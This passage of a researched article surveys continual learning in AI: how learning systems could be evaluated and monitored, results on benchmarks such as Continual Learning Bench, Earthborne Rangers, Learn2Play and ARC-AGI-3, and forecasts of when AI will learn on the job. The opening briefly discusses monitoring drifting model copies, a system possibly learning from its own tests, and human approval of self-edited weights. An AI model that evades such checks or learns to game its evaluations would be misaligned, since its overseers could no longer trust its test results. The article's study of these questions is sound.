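Responsibility would be harder to assign too. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may know far less than the developer about how to prevent discrimination. Someone could monitor each copy continuously, but this would reduce the privacy of the agent and the clients. If the changed weights were on the agent's own computer, the developer might not be able to monitor them at all.

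Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops, as well as how it behaves at release. Evaluators would put copies through long periods of simulated use, with tasks set by the evaluators, simulated users or the system itself. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test what each copy can do and tends to do. Switching off learning also addresses the Oxford group's concern that a system might learn from its tests. The evaluators would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change.

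Such predictions might not be reliable. Two nearly identical copies could develop very differently after a small difference in experience, much as small errors ruin long-range weather forecasts. A system could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which show up in the simulations. A single example would demonstrate either problem, but successful tests can't rule them out, however many are run. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own and say that only evidence from real systems can show how serious these problems are.

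The Oxford group suggests retesting a system once it drifts past a set limit from its tested state, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. A stricter safeguard is to test every update before it takes effect. Fan and colleagues, whose model edits its own weights, want a person to approve each edited model, according to The Rio Times. In eight reported sessions, their model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five.

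Testing every update makes a learning system more like a series of ordinary versions and brings back some of the delay. If a thorough evaluation takes 30 days, ten lessons that each build on the last will take at least 300 days, however quickly the system can train. A system that learns overnight can avoid that delay only if its evaluation is much shorter or skipped entirely.

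## Whether current systems improve with practice

If retraining and notes are enough, the wholesale company's assistant should be better at its job in May than in January, even though its weights haven't changed. Several research groups tested for this kind of improvement in 2026. Early results were discouraging, but by October the best models were learning noticeably from practice in some games.

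Researchers can test whether a system improves with practice by running the same system on the same tasks with and without its earlier experience. The difference between the two scores is its learning gain. This comparison rules out two other explanations for good performance. An assistant may do well on its fortieth task because the task was easy, and a newer model may beat an older one on every task without improving while in use.

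### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) contains six series of tasks built around this comparison. Agents fix bugs in two Python projects, query an unfamiliar database, forecast furniture sales, estimate survival rates for a fictional disease, work out which radio channels are in use, and play poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each series has a hidden structure that helps with later tasks once an agent knows it, and the agent can discover it only by doing the work. Two or three experts checked that each series was realistic and that experience should help.

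The database series is a lot like the wholesaler's January. An agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used. The database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and its column names are obscure abbreviations. After question 20, a migration renames one table, splits some dates into two columns and adds a new price column beside the outdated one. An agent that still trusts everything it learned before the migration will get some answers wrong.

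The six series use different scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. A negative gain means that the system scored lower with its history than without it.

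On the database questions, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 0.21 when it started afresh each time and 0.55 when it kept one conversation going, a normalised gain of 44%. The table shows averages over all six series, with the paper's figures beside those from the live leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. With "full context", the agent keeps the whole record of its earlier tasks in its context window. With the notepad, the model keeps rewriting a set of notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task.

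| System | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full context, Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
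| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Full context with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain in the paper, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than dedicated memory systems. It clearly worked better than ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full context with the same model and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 matched full context with GPT-5.4 in the paper and is ahead of it on the leaderboard, so the conclusion doesn't hold for Mem0. The order of the top few systems could also easily change, because the margin of error for full context with GPT-5.4 is plus or minus 9.1 percentage points.

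Snorkel AI's leaderboard differs from the paper in two other important ways. Claude Code matches full context on Sonnet 4.6, and the notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is twice as large. But both cover the same twelve systems, all using models released by April 2026, so we can't tell from either whether the models released in autumn learn better.

Full context is also limited by the size of the context window. The longest series has 120 short poker hands and the shortest has 12 forecasts. At 500,000 tokens a task, as in the earlier example, a million-token window would hold the wholesale assistant's current task and the full record of only one earlier task. The company would need notes or some other compressed memory within the first day, so the weaker results for notes are more relevant to it than the best score in the table.

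### Gains that are easy to misread

Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the largest gain of any system on the survival estimates, but it also had the lowest score. A system would score zero on this series by giving the study's overall survival rate for every group of patients. Sonnet totalled about −1.58 without its history and −0.78 with it, so even with experience it did worse than that simple guess. A company choosing an assistant should therefore look at both the gain and the score.

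The same notepad made Sonnet much worse at poker. Over 120 hands against the same opponents, it won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it played each hand without any history, but only 115 with its notes. When it kept the full record of play instead, it won about 340, though the improvement over playing without a history was barely larger than its standard error.

Some of the mistakes came from agents holding on to wrong beliefs. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form one early and keep it after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. The wholesaler would face this problem after its database change in April.

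Agents could also change their minds too easily. In the sales series, one agent decided after a forecast that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. The next feedback was slightly worse, so it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted that sales would grow from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. The underlying growth rates in this series are constant, so a sensible forecaster would have combined several years of evidence instead of starting again after each year.

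In another case the agent had useful information but didn't apply it. It was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients, and the variables that defined 28 of them were missing from the current study but present in earlier ones. The agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same estimate. Better storage wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't recognise that what it knew was relevant.

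A lesson can also be correct for one kind of work and harmful for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this over twelve rounds of code repair with several recurring task types. When the agent retrieved only lessons from the same type of task, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 randomly ordered runs, an agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with shared memory therefore scored about 0.008 lower than the one that never updated its memory.

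### Keeping the evidence or keeping the lesson

Summaries save space, but an agent that keeps only its conclusions can't easily check them later. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learn2Play Bench*, using 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules go against common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. A model can't rely on what it learned about offices in training, so an improvement is good evidence that it learned from playing.

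Agents play most of the games five times and the five hardest ones ten times. The researchers define the gain as the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three, which differs from the definition Asawa and colleagues use. They also ran a version in which the agent forgot everything between attempts, which allows a comparison of scores with and without a history.

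Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 over all attempts without a history and 48.0 with the complete record of earlier attempts in its context. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 without the history and 48.2 with it. Both models therefore learned a good deal from a handful of games without any change to their weights.

For Kimi K3, the complete record of its experience worked at least as well as every method that turned that experience into lessons, rules or workflows. Li, Qiu and colleagues explain this with a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system using Opus 5 wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the original record could have seen that it had tried only one combination.

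The advantage of complete records was less clear with Opus 5. It gained 11.4 points with the full record, 11.6 with written reflections on each attempt and 12.3 with a bank of reusable lessons. It gained the most, 21.3 points, with OpenCode, a coding agent that lets the model use files, run calculations and decide when to look back at earlier feedback. Kimi K3 gained about the same with OpenCode as with the full record. A stronger model may benefit more from managing its own memory, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts, but two models are too few to be confident.

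Knowing the rules didn't always make an agent good at the game. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it assigned rooms without planning ahead and had nowhere safe to put a later guest. Agents also tended to stop looking for better strategies once they had found one that partly worked. They learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed between attempts, even if the rules stayed the same, and the effect tended to be larger for the weaker models.

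### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI has followed one test long enough to show how fast the results changed. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the test, in which models repeatedly play the opening of an obscure board game where a single player explores a wilderness using a deck of cards. The opening covers five in-game days and takes an experienced person two to four hours. It has 21 objectives, most of which the player has to discover. A model normally plays ten times and knows that only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

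A playthrough is too long for the context Epoch allows, so software compacts the context several times in each game, replacing older material with a summary. The model can also write notes, which are its main way of keeping precise information. The test is therefore closer to the wholesaler's situation than one in which the whole history fits in the context.

At first, AI systems showed almost no improvement with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better after as many as 30 playthroughs than at the start. An expert human achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than the models did. The models scored higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

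Most of the trouble came from fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets 15 rounds a day, while someone playing at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. An observant player would notice the days ending early and start dealing with threats before pursuing objectives, but the models didn't learn to do this.

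The models also experimented very little. Even a rough classification gives 32 types of starting deck, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest might score twice as much as the weakest, so a player with eight or more practice games has good reason to try several. The older Opus 4.1 explored the decks four to five times more widely than Opus 4.8.

Epoch then gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added between 2 and 3.5 objectives. The July models therefore struggled both to write good notes and to use them, which suggests that a new model may not benefit immediately from its predecessor's notes. But a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was how the advice was written.

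### An audit, thirteen people and one card

At the end of July, Epoch changed how it measures learning. It now compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two and is told that both count. Each result is the better of the last two playthroughs. This separates the effect of practice from initial ability, much as Asawa and colleagues do, although the model can still take notes and learn a little during the short run.

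Generality Labs, an independent organisation that Epoch AI had hired, audited the original version of the test that month. It found the game rich and well constructed but criticised the test as a measure of continual learning, because the set-up could prevent models from showing how well they can learn. It recommended runs without notes or compaction to find out what each contributed. Epoch AI replied that the new two-playthrough runs partly address this, since they involve far fewer notes and summaries. Removing both would be impractical because models need several compactions to finish even one game.

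The auditors also found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch refused because keeping notes in order is one of the abilities it wants to measure. It rejected a suggestion to warn models before compaction for a similar reason. When the auditors asked for many more playthroughs, Epoch tried 18 but later stopped because the extra games had little effect. Epoch found the argument for a single compaction method compelling, but kept each developer's own method, saying that users would normally have access to it.

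Epoch's test is better for someone buying an assistant, who wants to know how well it keeps notes without a special routine. Finding out whether notes can ever be enough requires testing the strongest note-taking setup available, and Epoch accepts that its test probably doesn't show the upper limit of what notes can achieve.

A gain of two or three objectives from practice is hard to interpret, because changing one setting can have an effect of the same size. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when software compacted its context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the end of its window. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the smaller limit.

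Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch paid 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions, and 13 of them finished. They came from the test makers' networks, and some already knew the game. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch can't make a person forget eight games, so it measures human learning by comparing a player's last two games with the first two. This could exaggerate their learning if players used the early games to explore, although Epoch found nobody who treated those games as throwaways. The human and AI learning scores are therefore only roughly comparable.

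Then, in September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the test's creators. The card let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had also used the card, and earlier models had played it without recognising how powerful it was.

Epoch banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the reference material. In tests, the ban had little effect on the scores of several other strong models. The ban makes sense because a player can record the trick in a single sentence, and Epoch wants to know whether many smaller lessons add up. Still, finding the card was a real achievement, just as it would be if the wholesaler's assistant discovered one query that made half its other work unnecessary.

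High scores don't show how much of the improvement came from practice. Astra could have recognised the card's value from the rules before its first game. Epoch AI therefore needs to compare results from two and ten playthroughs. At the time of the audit, the difference was negative or too small to distinguish from zero, but by October it was clearly positive. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models achieved between two and three more.

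Five objectives is a large gain, but the normalised gain depends on how many Opus 5.5 achieved with two playthroughs. If it had achieved 8 of the 21, the normalised gain would be 5 ÷ 13, or 38%. If it had achieved 12, the gain would be 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. The result also comes from a single setting. Epoch tests new models with and without the banned card, and in a version where a lead agent can send up to four others to play separate games. If the card was available, some of the five objectives may have come from discovering it.

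Epoch says that more capable models have been taking better notes and gaining more from practice. This supports the prediction in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that poor note-taking would improve with general intelligence. It also makes the July results weaker evidence that models with fixed weights can't learn on the job.

### Learning the rules within one environment

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter period. It places a model in an abstract, turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The model has to work out how the game behaves by trying things, then use what it has learned on later levels. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Scores rose quickly in 2026. R&D World reports that every frontier system scored below 1% at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading at 0.50%. MINT Research (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16% for Claude Opus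 5 in July, up from a previous official best of 7.78%.

The results for Astra show how much depends on what a model can keep between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations with a method designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize says it will report both from now on, so the scores before Astra presumably came from the Standard harness.

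| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The weights are the same in both columns. At low effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Astra's notes were unusually precise, with their own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, but they still left out a lot it could have used. The harness that preserved the reasoning was also cheaper at every level of effort, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

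This comparison favours long contexts over notes, but it may exaggerate the weakness of notes if OpenAI trained Astra to work with its own reasoning record and the Standard harness was less familiar to it. The wholesaler also controls its own notes, whereas hidden reasoning would be useful to a later model only if the developer let that model read it and the model could make sense of it.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from tests with around 500 members of the public. This counts against the claim that models always need far more experience than people to learn something new. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the action count doesn't include the model's thinking between moves. ARC Prize itself says the games don't capture the complexity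 of the real world.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't require lasting learning. The notes only have to last until the end of one game, so a model could get a perfect score and retain nothing the next day. In an experiment with another harness, Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. An agent could keep such programs after the game and reuse them, but the score doesn't depend on whether it does.

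The human comparison in *Learn2Play Bench* is more mixed. The best human player reached a peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for Astra. But Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 over all attempts, compared with the player's 53.5, and improved slightly more between the first and last attempts. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that people tried more varied strategies than the models and repeated themselves less, which may explain their higher peaks. Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points, although four other models had higher average scores.

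### From a few days to six months

Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, while six months at the wholesaler is about 1,000 working hours. Some newer tests are longer, but none runs for anything close to six months. EdgeBench, from ByteDance's AI brand Doubao (2026), has 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours, and some extended runs last more than 72. An agent can do a lot of thinking in three days, but it can't find out whether next month's orders matched its forecast.

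Longer chains of work also make it harder to tell learning from ability. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 workplace tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level before trying the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. A system that could not learn but had a fixed 75% chance of passing any level it reached would get nearly the same results, passing 46% of the levels and finishing 24% (0.75⁵) of the tasks.

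Opus 5 may still have learned a lot. The later levels build on earlier ones, so a system without memory would probably have done worse on them. Letting agents revise failed work after feedback also raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, which shows that agents can use a correction on the current task. Measuring how much they carried forward to the next task would require a comparison run without the earlier history.

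More controlled tests could separate these effects. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues that gives agents controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and reasoning about language. AgentCL tests memory and the ability to combine what was learned from different tasks. The wholesale assistant would need that ability to connect a sales office's late confirmations with a forecast that was always too high. Continual AutoResearch applies a similar idea to machine learning research. Each task is a full cycle of forming ideas, running code and choosing a solution, and the researchers measure how earlier work affects where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

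Tacit knowledge is harder to test. People wrote the rules of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* and the habits of the poker opponents, so a note could in principle contain them. *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work, but its graders check each submission against criteria with a single expected outcome. Neither method would measure whether an assistant had developed an editor's feel for what an audience finds funny. Good results on these tests are therefore weaker evidence that a system can learn the skills in Patel's examples than that it can learn the wholesaler's table structure.

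The tests also don't show whether changing the weights would work better. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that store experience in context or external memory, though their benchmark is open to other systems and they hope researchers will add methods that train the model as it works. *Learn2Play Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam* also kept the weights fixed. Until someone runs both kinds of system on the same series of tasks, a low score for a system that keeps notes could mean either that notes are a poor place to store experience or that the tasks are hard to learn.

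These researchers also did not test the handover that the retraining view depends on. In *Continual Learning Bench*, EBR-bench and *Learn2Play Bench*, the model reads its own notes. A direct test would be fairly simple. Opus 5 could play eight games of Earthborne Rangers and leave its notes to Opus 5.5, which would then play two scored games. Epoch could compare the result with Opus 5.5's results in two games when it starts with an empty notebook and when it has played eight practice games of its own.

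## How existing definitions and forecasts treat continual learning

Continual Learning Bench and similar tests report a separate score for what a system gains from experience. Definitions and forecasts of AI capability rarely treat this gain separately. Some give lasting memory its own component, while others predict that learning will come from increasingly frequent training. The best-known capability trends don't include learning from experience as a variable.

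### Ten points out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It proposes to measure this with ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and vision, derived from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

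One of the ten components is long-term memory storage, which covers learning new information and keeping it. Four of its ten points are for linking things together, such as a face with a name or a user with their preferences. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and three are for exact recall, for example of a shopping list. GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored zero on all of these, even though the total score rose from 27% to 57%.

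In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed only those two models. Anyone can score a newer one by hand, because the definition is a collection of tasks, not an automatic test. But the assessor would have to decide whether notes count as memory. GPT-5 got the zero even though ChatGPT could already save facts about its users when GPT-5 came out, so memory outside the model apparently didn't count. A current assistant with good notes could probably handle the shopping list and still get zero from an assessor who doesn't count notes.

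Full marks on this component wouldn't show that a system gets better at its job, either. The component tests whether a system remembers, for example, that the head of finance wants returns shown separately, but not whether it can work out why one region's forecasts are always too high. One point of the reasoning score comes closer, because it tests whether a model can infer an unstated sorting rule after being told which of its guesses were right. GPT-5 scored zero on this too, although GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a newer model would earn the point.

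Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that retains nothing between sessions loses only ten points, and he doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with averages that don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. GPT-5's four working-memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9. (A strict geometric mean would be 0, so the calculation evidently replaces zeros with a tiny number.)

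The choice of average greatly affects how much continual learning counts toward the overall score. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 1% to 50% of its maximum and nothing else changed, the ordinary total would rise from about 57 to 62, while the geometric mean of the ten abilities would rise from about 39 to 57. Neither is correct for every purpose. Forgetting matters little to someone who asks a model unrelated one-off questions, but a lot to the wholesale company. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

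A single memory component also combines two abilities, and a system can have one without the other. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists keeping track of a persistent state separately from learning and adaptation. The mistakes in Continual Learning Bench support this distinction, since one agent had the survival data it needed but failed to apply it. But the taxonomy has no scores, so it can't show how large the gap between the two abilities is in practice.

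### An indicator without a grade

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, also treats continual learning as a separate item. Its paper *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, lists continual learning after deployment as one of eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most cognitive labour. The paper draws on published research, expert interviews and a workshop at the institute, and its assessment dates from September 2025.

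AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarises interviews with experts. It discusses continual learning under adaptability, or "learning on the job", which AISI expects to improve through better use of context windows or quick, efficient changes to the weights. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. This is stronger evidence because AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough.

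AISI names two kinds of evidence to watch. The first is scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, benchmarks that test how well a model uses what it has been told. Longer context windows alone could raise these scores, without any system getting better at its work. The second is methods that let models adapt their own weights to new information, particularly if developers use them beyond laboratory demonstrations. Cursor's updates from live use only partly fit this description, because its engineers decide what to reward.

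The summary gives no grade for continual learning. It reports significant advances in every category and says that all of them need more.

A list of separate indicators can hide common causes. AISI treats reliability as a separate limitation from continual learning, noting that models often sound confident when they are wrong. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) attributes this to the lack of continual learning, arguing that a model can't identify the limits of its competence because it has no record of what it has and hasn't experienced. If so, solving continual learning would also make models more reliable. AISI mentions another possible cause: training rewards confident claims. A developer could fix that without changing how the model learns after release, so the two limitations may be less closely connected than *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests.

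### Daily updates in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, continual learning emerges gradually from faster training. A fictional company, OpenBrain, develops a series of models to speed up its own AI research. Training never really finishes, even for the early model Agent-1, because OpenBrain keeps replacing it with versions that have been trained on more data or had a weakness fixed.

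In the AI 2027 scenario, by early 2027 OpenBrain runs reinforcement learning on its leading model almost continuously and updates the weights every day. It then finds a more efficient way to train on the results of tasks that took much effort. For example, if a model needs a thousand attempts to solve a problem, training on the successful attempt might let the next version solve similar problems in a few attempts.

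If the update interval and the release delay are both one day, a lesson takes an average of a day and a half to reach a released model. For Anthropic's Fable models, the average was 138 days. OpenBrain also avoids a problem that the wholesale company would have. OpenBrain's model does AI research inside the company, so the same organisation owns the records of the work and trains the model.

The AI 2027 scenario doesn't depend on a model that learns from as few examples as a person does. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, has explained that this efficiency comes later, after AI systems have sped up research. By October 2027 in the story, many thousands of AI copies are doing research, and the gap between human and AI learning efficiency is closing quickly.

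AI Futures Project has twice compared its scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at about 70–90% in August. These are overall figures and don't measure how often developers update weights. The scenario has daily updates starting in January 2027, 21 months after its publication. If they slipped in the same proportion as overall progress, they would start between March and October 2027 on the August estimate, or around December 2027 on the February estimate.

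A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objected that the scenario never defined "frequently". The reader had imagined a model that trained on the news every day or week, yet people were still waiting for Anthropic to finish Sonnet 5. Large general models are indeed updated less often than that, but Cursor's coding model could already get more than one update a day in March 2026. Cursor's modest gains suggest that frequent updates arrived before the efficient learning that makes them so powerful in the scenario.

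### What a single score can register

Two of the most widely used measures of AI progress do not explicitly address continual learning. One is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability.

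Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to construct a comparable score from mathematics benchmarks. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Because each model has a single θ, the formula gives the same chance whether a question comes first or after 39 related ones, so it can't represent the effect of practice.

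Some learning still affects these measures. Retraining affects them directly because each new version gets its own score. In-context learning affects them too, since an agent that reads unfamiliar code, runs tests and corrects its mistakes during a task will complete more tasks. Longer tasks usually require more in-context learning, so a model with a longer time horizon is probably better at it. A model that could finish a six-month project in one run would have to learn along the way whatever the project required.

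These measures miss learning that carries over from one task to the next. Suppose a new programmer takes eight hours to fix a bug, five of them spent understanding the company's code. The next bug in the same code might take her only three. A model that starts afresh has to read the code again, but a benchmark with one task from each codebase can't measure this difference. A fast model may lose little time by rereading the code, but it could cause bigger problems by repeating a mistake that a colleague corrected last week.

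WeirdML, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, comes slightly closer to measuring learning from experience. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and the model can presumably use the result of one attempt in the next. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, while progress on the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics score did. On those three, models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models.

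Learning from a few attempts isn't necessarily falling behind. Epoch AI suggests that developers simply haven't trained models to work under such tight limits. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change with much confidence. The limitations of the other three measures matter more here. Those measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so faster progress on them is weak evidence about jobs where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

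In its analysis, Epoch AI treats release frequency only as something to correct for. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for the days between releases, and its main conclusions held. This correction is right for a study of capability, but it doesn't show how long customers wait for an update or what their assistants learn in the meantime.

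The AI Futures Project's August update also bases forecasts on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programming. Uplift measured at work would include the benefits of an assistant that remembers the corrections it was given, but a forecaster couldn't separate them from the benefits of a better model.

### Forecasts with dates

Several people have said when they expect AI to learn on the job, but they don't all mean the same thing.

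| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | 50% chance by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance by the end of 2028, in reply to Patel |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix several weaknesses of agents, including this one |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution during 2026 |
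| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of a solution within a year or two |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context will be good enough, and this will be clear within the year |

Patel sets the most demanding standard. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would, and he wants the same for every kind of white-collar work. Mowshowitz only expects notes and instructions to work well enough to be useful, so he and Patel could both turn out to be right. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, forecasts a decade for a longer list of problems that also includes using computers and handling images and sound, so his forecast is not an estimate for continual learning alone.

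Kokotajlo could agree with Patel about how hard continual learning is and still give an earlier date, because he expects AI to speed up the research. He expects AI to surpass the best human programmers, which would speed up research on algorithms, and then to automate AI research altogether. An advance that seems to belong in 2032 could then arrive in the same year that research is automated. Suppose the remaining work would take people four and a half years, from the start of 2028 to the middle of 2032. If automation made research five times as fast from the start of 2028, the work would be finished in about eleven months. If the same speed-up came two years later, the work would be finished in the middle of 2030.

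The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on when AI will automate research and how much that will speed research up. Kokotajlo's argument is weaker if automating research requires continual learning, because the speed-up is supposed to produce continual learning and so could not come first. Greenblatt thinks developers can automate research first with other methods, while Byrnes doubts that language models can make the conceptual advances by themselves.

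Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the easiest prediction to check. According to Transformer, he said that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Some evidence supports his prediction. For example, Cursor makes updates based on live use, and newer models improved with practice at Epoch AI's board game.

But by autumn 2026 the prediction had come true only if interpreted generously. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, from April, still found that most deployed systems don't learn from experience after training. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that memory features are widely used, but that changing a model's weights after release is a subject of research. The taxonomy from August still lists learning and adaptation among the unresolved gaps.

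Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a stricter standard to Transformer. A system that learns like a person would have to collect its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories. Cursor's system collects its data automatically, but people define the problem for it. Liu thought Nested Learning, the method behind Google's Hope model, probably just made models forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, who was lead author on the Nested Learning paper, said the method might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it.

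### A survey with nine sets of answers

The LessWrong sequence on continual learning also includes a survey of people who work on AI safety. Ten people responded, and one asked that their answers not be presented. All the questions were optional, so some results come from only six or seven people. The organisers call the survey fairly low-effort.

Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. One respondent who said 40% would have said about 65% if working prototypes had counted, even ones too expensive, unreliable or insecure for wide use. Another expected widespread agents to take 10 to 15 years.

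Respondents thought continual learning was more likely to arrive by the time AI could do most of the world's work. Four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first AI systems able to do most full-time jobs, or work that earns more than half of the world's wages, would be continual learners. Three of them gave more than 70%.

Answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. Some of this disagreement may come from the definition, which two respondents read as requiring changes to the weights. Someone with that view could give a low probability while still expecting assistants that keep notes to be widely used. Another respondent thought continual learning might be closer than the organisers imagined, because the copies of a model working inside AI companies may already share much of what they learn through code and skill files.

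## When a separate dimension would improve a forecast

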